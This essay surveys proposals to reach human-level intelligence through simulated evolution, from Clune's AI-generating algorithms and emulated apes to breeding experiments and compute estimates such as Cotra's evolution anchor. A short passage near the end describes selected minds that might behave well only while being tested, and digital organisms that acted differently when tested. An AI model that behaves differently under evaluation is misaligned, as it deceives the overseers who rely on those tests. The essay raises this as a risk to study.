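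Evolution is also attractive when trials take few resources and a designer can run thousands side by side, or when one good answer isn't enough. Salimans's humanoids learned to walk sideways and backwards as well as forwards, a variety the team never saw with the reinforcement learning method they used for comparison. Ba and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. Given several attempts at a problem, a model trained with evolution was more likely to get at least one right than a model trained with GRPO. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) uses evolution strategies specifically to widen the range of solutions a model finds.

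### Evolution outside, learning inside

A designer can use both methods, as Gupta's team did when they evolved robot bodies and let each robot learn to walk. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes building general intelligence in a similar way, using an "AI-generating algorithm" with three parts. One searches for network architectures, one searches for the rules by which the networks learn, and one keeps generating environments for them to learn in. An outer search, which could be evolutionary, would shape the learners, and each learner would then acquire skills during its own lifetime.

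Clune argues first from the history of computer vision. Researchers spent decades designing feature detectors by hand, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook these detectors. Clune expects learned architectures and learning rules to overtake hand-designed ones too. The second argument is that evolution on Earth produced human minds from simple replicators, so Clune's approach is the only one "that we are certain can work".

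The arithmetic gives some support to this division. If the outer search sets only 300 numbers, such as the sizes of layers and the strengths of learning rules, and gradient descent sets the billion parameters, 30 trials give the outer search a direction that scores about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is more than a thousand times higher than the score from 30 trials if the outer search had to set the billion parameters itself.

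The objection is that every trial now includes a whole course of learning, so a thousand trials take as much computation as training a thousand networks. Training each network only briefly may not show which would do best after longer training. Clune conceded that natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and that nobody knew how to simplify it enough to run on the computers of the coming years. The third part, inventing useful environments, had also received very little research. Clune still thought that this route would probably reach general AI before the usual one, in which people discover the necessary components and put them together, but was very uncertain.

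By late 2026, gradient descent had produced far more capable AI systems than simulated evolution had. The most capable systems, including those that have proved famous conjectures, first learn by gradient descent to predict human writing. Reinforcement learning, which also uses gradients, then trains them on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. In early 2026, Abdi and colleagues described the methods used for this later training as "exclusively gradient-based". Developers don't publish every detail, so some may use evolution for part of the tuning, but no simulated evolution starting from scratch has produced anything close to these abilities.

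Elements of Clune's plan have appeared in AlphaEvolve and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped develop, but both rely on language models already trained with gradient descent.

Gradient descent had an advantage over evolution because it could draw on an enormous record of human thought. Natural evolution had no such record, and neither did the simulated agents that started with random networks. An engineer who has the record but ignores it would have to rediscover much of what people have already worked out.

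## Starting from an animal-like model

Human writing lets an engineer skip much of what evolution had to do. Another shortcut would be to start with a working copy of an animal. A rat, for example, already sees, moves, remembers places and learns from experience, so a search that began with a copy of one would only have to add what a rat lacks.

The proposal can be written as a procedure.

1. Obtain an animal-like model. It could be an emulation, which is a simulation copied from a real brain, or a virtual animal trained to behave like a real one.
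2. Decide what may vary, such as the strength of the connections, the number of neurons or the rules by which the model learns.
3. Make many copies, each with small random changes.
4. Let every copy live and learn for a while, then score it on problems it has not met before.
5. Keep the best copies, change them slightly, and go back to step 4.

### Apes before people

The idea has two separate origins. One is the "animat" programme, which Stewart Wilson named in the mid-1980s by shortening "artificial animal". *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals* (Hahm, 2025) describes the programme's aim as simulating animal-level intelligence and then building on it until it reaches the human level. *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1992), an early paper from the University of Sussex, came close to the procedure above. It argued that a genetic algorithm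 should be used as a way to improve an existing animat, "not as a search through the complete space of animats". It reasoned that each species adapted what its ancestors had left it, rather than being the solution to a problem posed four billion years ago, so an artificial population should also consist of close relatives whose genomes lengthen very gradually.

The programme's results are still modest. Hahm tried several kinds of brain, body and world. The best populations of animats sustained nearly half their numbers by feeding and breeding on their own, and the software had to supply the rest.

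The other origin is the discussion of brain emulation. In *If we are lucky, our pets may keep us as pets*, Templeton (2001) argued that because scientists test new techniques on animals first, the first sophisticated emulated brain would probably be a chimpanzee's. Law and ethics would restrict experiments on an emulated human much more than on an emulated ape. Researchers would therefore enlarge the parts of the chimpanzee brain that are larger in humans, add information from human scans, and perhaps run a thousand variants at once, each living through years in a day. Templeton expected this to reach human level "quite quickly", although the result might then need human parents to raise it.

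*Uploaded Bonobos* (2015), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, explicitly mentions selection, which it describes as "making many copies of the smartest ems [emulations], with small changes to some copies". The post analyses a scenario in which an emulated bonobo takes one to ten years to reach human-level abilities. It calls this scenario plausible but uses it to illustrate a risk rather than to make a forecast. Its main doubt is that adding neurons to an existing mind may be hard, in which case the bonobo's small brain would limit its abilities.

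The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed that robots would advance in stages, from the level of insects to that of vertebrates and then humans, but he did not expect them to start from a copied brain. He expected customers to decide which models survived, and wrote that "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice". He thought emulated animals would lose this competition because they would be expensive to run and too poorly understood to modify.

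### Seven million years

The main argument for the proposal is that evolution has already taken this step, and did so quickly. According to Barras (2024), the oldest known member of the human line had a brain of about 360 cubic centimetres some 7 million years ago, and the average today is 1,350. Animals with nervous systems have existed for more than half a billion years, so this increase took little more than 1% of that time. Most of the growth came late. Schoenemann reports that skulls from more than 150 individuals show a roughly threefold increase in brain size over about 3 million years.

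Moravec estimates that the largest nervous systems on Earth doubled in mass about every 15 million years. Brains in the human line doubled about every 3.7 million years, roughly four times as fast, partly because bodies grew too.

Natural selection also didn't favor intelligence alone. The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20–25% of the body's energy at rest, according to Inference. On the standard account, walking on two legs also kept the pelvis narrow, which made large-headed babies hard to deliver. A mutation that improved thinking could easily have died out because it required too much food or killed mothers in childbirth. An engineer can give a simulated ape as much food as it needs and leave out the limit that childbirth places on head size.

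Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, reads the same record as evidence that most of the evolution behind human intelligence happened before the human line began. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he notes that humans and chimpanzees share the vast majority of their brain structures, and calls human intelligence "the icing on top of the cake that is chimpanzee intelligence". He doubts that size was the main change, because selection can enlarge an organ quickly and a fourfold enlargement alone would have taken much less time than it did. The brain's ways of processing information probably improved too. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient brain would have shrunk, since a smaller one could have done the same job on less food. Brains grew instead, so the improvements seem to have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

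A standard result from population genetics shows how few changes could have happened one after another. A new mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and if it does, this takes about

| 2 × ln(N) / s generations |

where N is the size of the population. Yudkowsky's example is an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000. The mutation then has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. The human line has had perhaps 300,000 generations, which is enough for about 340 such mutations in sequence. Many others can spread at the same time, but a mutation that helps only in the presence of another has to wait until that one is common. This limit would explain why the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain instead of a new organ. It is also the most encouraging part of the argument for an engineer,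 because it suggests that no very long chain of dependent changes separates the two.

The 1% figure can mislead, though, because elapsed time is a poor measure of how much selection took place. Once our ancestors competed mainly by outwitting one another, selection on the brain may have become far more intense. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that it was a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, which would allow much improvement in a short period. His conclusion was also about human engineers, who can plan ahead, and he expects mutation and selection to get stuck where a person would not.

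### What a lone ape would miss

Part of the difference between apes and humans lies outside the brain. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes how everything a generation of animals learns is lost when its members die, whereas humans pass on some of what they learn. *General Evolvable Brains*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, suggests that our ancestors' brains eventually became good enough to copy one another's behaviour reliably. Practices could then evolve, and they evolved much faster than genes.

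A simulated ape alone in a computer has nobody to learn from. Even a modern human would not work out algebra alone in one lifetime, so an intelligence test that includes algebra measures culture as well as the brain.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted at length in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, argues that the human line advanced abruptly because selection pressures changed. Selection had not favored designing tools or building up knowledge in chimpanzees. A parent gains little fitness by teaching, even if the whole group would benefit, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things may have gone unselected for millions of years. Once selection began to favor these abilities, our ancestors improved rapidly. If Christiano is right and an engineer scores copies of the model on problem solving from the start, the copies should improve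 sooner and more steadily than our ancestors did.

Ngo is less sure that evolution overlooked anything. Culture may be of little use to a species until its other abilities are good enough. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. On average, the skill then passes through about 1/(1 − p) learners before it is lost, which is two learners at 50% accuracy, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. Improving accuracy therefore helps much more when copying is already good. In a search that starts with poor copiers, small improvements in copying would barely raise fitness at first.

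Ngo gives a 40% chance that this is the main reason other animals lack advanced culture. He gives 45% to Christiano's explanation, that selection never directly favoured it, and 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for other animals to acquire. He calls all three figures very rough. He also finds it plausible that chimpanzees could acquire useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

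Experiments with living apes help separate the effects of the brain from those of culture. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues (2007) gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children were right about 74% of the time and the chimpanzees about 36%. The children were too young for school, but they had spent two years among people who talked to them.

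Kanzi, a bonobo, grew up among people too. At the age of eight he responded correctly to 72% of 660 spoken requests, many of them deliberately odd, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. He went far beyond any wild bonobo, so ape brains have abilities that ape society does not bring out. But the girl soon learned to speak in full sentences, while Kanzi never got past short combinations of symbols, so *Uploaded Bonobos* overstates his ability with language when it calls it "near-human".

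So culture explains some of the gap, but only one species had the brain to make full use of it. This suggests that the procedure should score copies on how well they learn from others, and raise them in groups or with human teachers. An engineer would not have to wait for culture to accumulate, because human culture already exists in a form that a computer can store.

Yudkowsky has suggested that the human advance was a cascade, in which one improvement made the next one advantageous. In a follow-up to his *Surprised by Brains* (2008), he guesses that modelling other minds led to modelling one's own, then to language, and then to politics, which rewarded cleverness. He admits that fossils don't show the order. If the order matters, evolution could stall under a series of tests that rewards the steps in a different order.

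### Guppies, flies and rats

The fossil record cannot show what happens when somebody selects for intelligence on purpose, but breeders have tried it on a small scale.

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for brain size. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first and then dissected both parents. They started one line with offspring from the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body size, and another with offspring from the quarter with the smallest. They did this in three separate populations, each starting with 75 pairs. After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9% bigger than in the small-brained ones. Females from the large-brained lines were better at learning whether two symbols or four marked the place with food, but males from those lines were not.

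As a trade-off, the large-brained lines of fish had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced 19% fewer young in their first brood. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe (2013) questioned how much one learning task can reveal about cognition, since a fish may do better because it is hungrier or less nervous.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki (2002) bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. In each generation, the flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later they got fresh jelly of both flavours without quinine, and the experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. The experimenters switched the bitter flavour every generation, so an inborn taste for one fruit did not help. From about generation 15, the flies clearly avoided the flavour that had been bitter. After 51 generations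 they learned faster and remembered longer than their ancestors, and they also did better with foods not used in the selection.

The improvement in learning also came with drawbacks. Larvae from the selected lines competed less well when food was scarce, and in a later experiment, flies bred for better learning lived about 15% shorter lives than unselected flies.

In the best-known and most discouraging experiment of this kind, selection had little further effect after the seventh generation. At Berkeley in the 1920s, Robert Tryon put 142 rats through a maze 19 times each and counted how often they entered a blind alley. He mated the best with the best and the worst with the worst. By the seventh generation, the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines hardly overlapped.

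Lloyd Searle (1949) then compared descendants of the two lines on about thirty measures. The bright rats were better in Tryon's maze, but the dull rats equalled or beat them in several other tests, including escape from water. The bright rats also worked harder for food, and the dull rats seemed frightened by the mechanical parts of the maze. Tryon's score did not separate learning from appetite or calmness around machinery, so he had selected for those traits at least as much as for learning.

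Upbringing can also outweigh the effects of selection. R. M. Cooper and John Zubek (1958) raised rats from two other lines, bred for good and bad performance in mazes, either in bare cages or in cages full of ramps, tunnels and toys.

| Upbringing | Errors by the bright line | Errors by the dull line |
|---|---|---|
| Bare cage | 169.7 | 169.5 |
| Ordinary laboratory cage | 117.0 | 164.0 |
| Cage full of objects | 111.2 | 119.7 |

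The lines differed greatly only when raised in the kind of cage the breeders had used during selection. The groups were small, with about a dozen rats or fewer in each, but the result raises a serious concern that a search in one virtual environment may find brains that do well when raised there and are unremarkable when raised elsewhere.

The flies are the best evidence for the proposal. Selection improved their general ability to learn within a few dozen generations, and the improvement carried over to new foods because the test had ruled out the shortcut. But the flies became better at something flies already do, and none of these experiments produced an animal that could solve a kind of problem its species couldn't.

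### One generation of progress

Breeders predict the result of selection with a simple formula:

| R = h² × S |

S is the difference between the chosen parents' average for a trait and the whole population's average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. R is the resulting gain in the next generation's average.

Suppose a breeder keeps the top 10% on a test of problem solving. If scores follow a bell curve, that group averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so S = 1.755. With a heritability of 0.5, R is 0.5 × 1.755, or about 0.88 standard deviations. On a scale like IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points, R is about 13 points in one generation.

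The gain shrinks after the first generation, so ten generations would add less than the 130 points that multiplying by ten gives. The chosen parents are more alike than members of the whole population, so their offspring vary less. If very many genes affect the trait and each has a tiny effect, the formula gives the following gains, in the original standard deviations.

| Generation | Heritability | Gain |
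|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that useful gene variants never run out. In a real population, the helpful variants become universal and the harmful ones vanish. Progress then depends on new mutations, which add variation very slowly. Inbreeding and side effects such as small broods also slow progress.

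How soon improvement stops varies widely. Tryon's rats stopped improving after about seven generations. In a University of Illinois experiment that began in 1896, maize kept responding to selection for more than a hundred generations, and its oil content rose from about 5% to about 20%.

A deeper problem with applying the formula to intelligence is that a standard deviation only describes how much individuals in one population differ. Human brain volume, for example, has a standard deviation of about 10%, and going from 360 to 1,350 cubic centimetres takes about 14 successive increases of 10%. By the formula, a breeder gaining 0.7 standard deviations per generation would finish in 20 generations, while our ancestors took about 300,000. Natural selection was certainly much weaker than selection by a breeder, but that doesn't mean 20 generations of breeding could turn an ape into a person.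 Living apes vary only by small differences between working ape brains, and adding these differences together may not lead to language.

Copies of a single simulated animal are identical, so S in the formula is zero until the engineer introduces random changes. Most random changes to a working brain do harm, so the search depends on how often a change helps, which no breeding experiment has measured. Copying does have one advantage over sexual reproduction, which is that a simulated rat can pass on everything that made it successful, while a real rat passes on only half its genes, shuffled with those of its mate. Only the part of a high score that came from luck in the test would not carry over.

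### Which animals exist on a computer

The procedure also needs a model to start from. As of the end of 2026, no simulated brain has the full abilities of any animal, even a worm.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, and often not whether one neuron excites or suppresses the other. One of the most complete models so far, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2024, simulates 136 of the neurons in detail and puts them in a virtual body that wriggles toward food. The team had to adjust the network's connections by gradient descent to make it behave like a worm's.

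In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the signal reached the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and most of the predictions they tested in real flies were correct. But the model's connections are fixed, so it cannot learn, and selection would have no learning ability to improve.

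Mouse models are much less complete. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. The whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. In the same year, the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly 10 million neurons on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation's wiring is based on measured averages instead of the connections of any one mouse, and it produces patterns of neural activity but no behaviour.

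Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that PATHFINDER, a Google Research tool, lets researchers proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of traced neurons per hour. A mouse brain has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so proofreading a map of the whole brain at that rate would take over 7 million hours. Asimov Press expects the first emulated human brain within the next few decades, but not in the next few years. An ape's brain is about a third the size of a human's, so an emulated ape brain may not come much sooner.

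Trained virtual animals are already available. Researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind built a virtual rat with a realistic skeleton and used reinforcement learning to make it imitate the movements of real rats. Activity in its network predicted activity in the real rats' brains. Another team similarly trained a virtual fly to walk and fly. These models move like animals, but they do not forage to survive, explore, or remember where they found food a week earlier. An engineer could add these abilities with more training, and the resulting model would be animal-like in the sense needed here without copying any animal.

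### A brain without a genome

A perfect emulation of a rat would be a snapshot of one adult brain, a list of neurons and the connections between them. It would not include the rat's genome or the process by which the genome grew the brain.

Natural selection changed brains by altering the instructions for growing them, not by editing individual connections. In the developing cortex, for example, the cells that produce neurons first multiply by dividing, so one extra round of division doubles their number and can roughly double the number of neurons. The new neurons then form connections, which adjust as the young animal learns. Two mutations of this kind could in principle enlarge a cortex fourfold, and every part of the brain would develop to suit the larger size. A single gene can also affect how well the finished brain learns. Genetic Literacy Project's *Animal uplift* (2018) mentions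 that mice with the human version of the FOXP2 gene learned routes through a maze faster.

A wiring diagram has no equivalent of such a mutation, so an engineer would have to choose something else to vary. Moravec quotes Valentino Braitenberg, who analysed small nervous systems, as saying that it is generally easier to build a circuit with a certain behaviour than to describe how an existing one achieves it.

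| What varies | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The strength of each connection | Needs only the scan | A fly has 50 million, and most changes damage something the brain has learned |
| A few settings for the whole brain, such as how fast connections change | Small search, and each change affects learning everywhere | Limited to what the existing structure can do |
| Copies of whole regions | Adds many neurons at once | The rest of the brain has no connections to the new region and must learn to use it |
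| Instructions for growing a brain | Closest to what evolution did | Nobody can yet simulate the growth of an animal's brain from its genes |

A search with the second option might well produce a quicker rat. It has so few settings that 30 copies would be enough to find a useful direction, while a search over 50 million connections would need far more. Real animals also differ in such settings, and these differences may account for some of the gains in Mery and Kawecki's flies. They are much less likely to explain the difference between a rat and a human.

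The third option resembles Templeton's idea of enlarging parts of a chimpanzee's brain. Adult brains adapt to new inputs to some extent, as when people learn to use implants that restore hearing. But an adult chimpanzee's brain would have to reorganise itself around a mass of blank tissue, and the concern in *Uploaded Bonobos* that extra neurons might not help is reasonable.

Growth instructions would solve this problem, but each candidate would have to grow and then learn everything from the beginning, as each robot did in Gupta's experiment. A chimpanzee takes more than ten years to mature. Even if a computer simulated its life a thousand times faster, childhood would last about four days, and a thousand generations in sequence would take more than ten years. The computing would add its own cost.

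Trained virtual animals avoid this difficulty because people designed them. Their genome could specify the network's layout and learning rules, as in Clune's plan, and training could determine the rest. However, such a model may lack whatever made real animal brains a good starting point for intelligence, and nobody knows exactly what that was.

### What else changes

Selecting for one trait usually changes others. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, reported that the researchers typically let only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed. Within a few generations, some cubs wagged their tails and whined for attention. Over the following decades, foxes with floppy ears, curled tails and patches of white fur also appeared, although nobody had selected for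 these.

Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2019) have since pointed out that the foxes came from Canadian fur farms, where people had already bred them for decades, and that some of the supposed side effects were present before Belyaev started. This history is less able to explain a change in behaviour that Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) found. Cubs from the tame line followed human gestures to hidden food as well as puppies did, and better than cubs from an unselected line. Selecting for temperament had therefore improved a skill that looks like social intelligence, and selecting for intelligence could equally well change temperament, for better or worse.

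In a model that might become cleverer than its owners, the most important side effect of selection is its effect on motives. A copy may score well on problems because, like Tryon's rats, it wants the reward more than its rivals do or is less easily distracted by fear. After many generations, the population could consist of intensely driven animals that were never selected for restraint or for goodwill toward people. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes another pressure, on related emulations that work together. Groups whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group have an advantage, so selection can favour loyalty to one's own copies. *Uploaded Bonobos* favours emulating some humans before any bonobo becomes superhuman.

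An engineer could include tests of behaviour in the score, but a clever animal might learn to behave well only during those tests. The digital organisms that stopped copying themselves in Ofria's test environment had no intelligence, and they still behaved differently when tested.

The search could also cause suffering on a large scale. A run with 1,000 copies per generation that keeps the best 10% discards 90,000 copies over a hundred generations. Many of them would have damaged brains, and some might live through years of simulated time in confusion or pain. Philosophers disagree about whether a simulation can feel anything. Some think experience depends only on what a brain does and would expect an accurate emulation of a rat to suffer as a rat does, while others think experience requires living tissue.

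Anders Sandberg, who has written about the ethics of brain emulation, recommends assuming that an emulated animal has the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. He also notes that an experimenter could give an emulation a perfect painkiller by switching off the activity that underlies pain. That would remove some of the suffering, but animals also learn from pain, so a search without pain would have to reward learning in some other way.

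## Estimating the computation needed

Nobody knows how many generations it would take to turn a simulated ape into something as intelligent as a person. The usual way to get a rough figure is to estimate the computation needed to repeat what evolution did, then estimate how much of it an engineer could skip.

The estimates give total computation in FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer) and computing speed in FLOP/s (operations per second). A year has about 30 million seconds, so a computer running at 10^20 FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

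### A billion years in one

Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer must be to simulate a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year. They left out the evolution that came before nervous systems, because engineers can power a computer with electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell.

They counted neurons instead of animals, since scoring a candidate means running its brain and scoring usually takes most of the computing. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that would make 10^24, which is generous because most small insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, and got 10^25. The speed of the computer is then

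| 10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9, the speed-up needed to fit a billion years into one |

The middle term depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Multiplying out Shulman and Bostrom's figures for several kinds of model gives these results.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed of the computer (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simplified into larger units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
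| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | about 10^40 |
| Neurons divided into many separate compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | about 10^43 to 10^44 |

Their published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches the table, but the lower end is a thousand times lower than the minimum their inputs imply. They don't show their working, but subtracting the three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for the simplified model twice would give 10^31.

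The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were getting ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which reaches 10^31 FLOP/s. That is clearly too little only if the low end of the estimate is 10^34.

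### Savings of unknown size

An engineer would not have to copy evolution's waste. Shulman and Bostrom list several places to save.

- Natural selection also works on traits unrelated to intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for example, keep evolving against each other without making anyone cleverer.
- A cleverer animal may need too much food or take too long to mature.
- In a dangerous environment, many animals die before learning can pay off.
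- Evolution gets stuck on low peaks that a person might notice and avoid, for example by arranging tests in order of difficulty.
- The same lethal mutations keep appearing, because evolution keeps no record of what has failed. It also can't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

They thought these savings would plausibly remove many orders of magnitude, but could find no basis for saying how many, and guessed "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Starting from 10^37 FLOP/s, the figure for very simple neurons, a reduction of five orders of magnitude leaves 10^32 FLOP/s, far beyond any computer, while a reduction of 25 leaves 10^12, which a single graphics chip can manage. So we can't tell from this estimate whether the project is impossible or could run on a home computer.

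Measuring the savings would require evolving intelligence with and without each one, and nobody has yet evolved it even once. The savings also overlap. A test that rewards only reasoning already removes the need to find food, so counting both savings in full overestimates the total.

### Cotra's total

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the same history as a total. Her report, often called Bio Anchors, tried to predict when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It used six comparisons with biology to guess how much computation training such a system would take, and gave the evolutionary one a weight of 10%. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt set out her inputs in a later review of the estimate, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*:

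| 10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals alive at a time × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP |

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm.

The 10^41 is a total number of FLOP, while the corrected low end of 10^34 from Shulman and Bostrom is a rate in FLOP/s. A computer running at that rate for a year performs about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, so the two estimates nearly agree. In both, all the nervous systems alive at one moment perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. The agreement is partly luck, because one estimate counts insects and the other counts worms, and using the very simple neurons would make the 2012 total a thousand times larger.

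Several people have criticised Cotra's figure. The sizes below are from Ahuja and Schmidt.

| Change to the estimate | Effect on the total of 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Add a world as detailed as the game Minecraft | adds 5 × 10^27 |
| Add a simulation of the atmosphere | adds 4 × 10^29 |
| Simulate living things atom by atom | raises it to 10^60 |
| Calculate from the energy the Earth receives, as Ege Erdil did | raises it to 10^45 |
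| Use the same energy at the efficiency of a human body | lowers it to 2 × 10^40 at most |
| Allow for evolution's inefficiency | lowers it by an unknown amount |

### The cost of a world

Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra had counted the computation done by animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. An animal's neurons respond to its environment, so a simulation has to include one.

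The Minecraft and atmosphere figures are so low because they assume a single computer of the kind that runs each simulation, working for a billion years. One game of Minecraft can't supply surroundings for Cotra's 10^21 worms, which would number about two million per square metre if spread over the Earth's surface. If simulating each worm's surroundings took a million FLOP/s, a hundred times as much as simulating its nervous system, the total would rise to about 10^43 FLOP.

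At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose estimates the computation atom by atom. The estimate multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, by a million to allow for other life and the environment, and by 10^16 seconds, assuming one FLOP per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one FLOP is probably much too low, and that arguably not all of those atoms mattered for the development of intelligence.

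They spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that could still produce intelligence. They couldn't decide how much detail it needed, how large it had to be, or which periods of history they could cut, and they eventually dropped the question. Cutting anything requires guessing which parts of the world mattered, so the estimate would no longer be based on what evolution used.

### Counting energy instead

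Erdil avoided counting animals by treating the whole Earth as a computer with a limited energy supply. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, proportional to the temperature. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of space, that much energy could erase about 10^47 bits.

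Erdil then reduced this number in four steps. A FLOP takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 erasures. Real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy. Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy contributes to evolution. The absolute temperature of the Earth's surface is about 100 times that of space, so each erasure needs 100 times the energy. That leaves roughly 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 in a billion years.

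Ahuja and Schmidt thought even this assumed too much efficiency. They replaced Landauer's minimum with the energy a human body uses per FLOP of brain activity, and got an upper bound of 2 × 10^40. Using the brain's energy alone gave 6 × 10^40. Their best guesses were much lower, around 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

The upper bounds are hard to reproduce from that description. A body uses about 100 watts, so a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^13 FLOP for each joule the body uses. The Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules, which would allow 4 × 10^46 FLOP, about two million times the published bound of 2 × 10^40. The published figure must therefore include large deductions or quite different inputs.

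Ahuja and Schmidt themselves call the conversion from energy to FLOP "very weird". They also note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, which is another weakness in using the conversion to limit how much computation an engineer would need.

Marius Hobbhahn, by contrast, argued that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient compared with current methods of training AI, and he cut the weight of Cotra's evolutionary estimate from 10% to 3%. His argument is a reason to expect AI to be developed by another method, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to evolve it.

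### What happened to the forecast

Cotra's wider forecast was that human-level AI would arrive around the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) judges that most of the forecast's reasoning held up but that the date now looks about twenty years too late.

Cotra's main error was underestimating how quickly training methods would improve. She expected better methods to reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but the real factor was about 3. Over five years, the first rate gives a reduction by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of about 240. Her figure came mainly from one paper on image recognition, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. The evolutionary estimate added little error, because the highest and lowest of the comparisons roughly cancelled out.

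The forecast's record also didn't test the evolutionary estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about as much computation as two seconds of Cotra's evolving world. Evidently a developer who trains on human writing by gradient descent needs only a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP. An engineer who evolves brains can't assume that so little computation will be enough, and the yearly improvements in training methods may not help with evolution.

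### From an ape to a person

An estimate that starts with an ape-like model can leave out most of the worms and insects. Ahuja and Schmidt report an argument by Erdil that all the abilities relevant to general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years. If that is right, earlier evolution matters only because it produced the ape-like starting point.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that 10,000 ape-like individuals are alive at any time, that the search lasts about 7 million years, as long as the human line has existed, and that simulating each brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s.

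| 10^4 individuals × 2.2 × 10^14 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 2 × 10^33 FLOP |

This is about 50 million times less than Cotra's total. The shorter period accounts for a factor of about 45. The rest comes from simulating 10,000 large brains instead of 10^21 tiny ones, which cuts the computation needed per second by a factor of a million.

The computation needed to simulate the environment also matters less here. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, giving every ape surroundings that take as much computing as 2,000 copies of Minecraft would only double the total.

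For comparison, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, puts the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning after the main training. The largest models may have used more, and in the same discussion Vladimir Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for Claude Fable 5.0.

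The ape-to-human search would therefore take about 20 million times as much computation as a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Simulating one 20-year life takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so 10^26 FLOP would be enough to simulate about 160 of the 3.5 billion lives the search requires.

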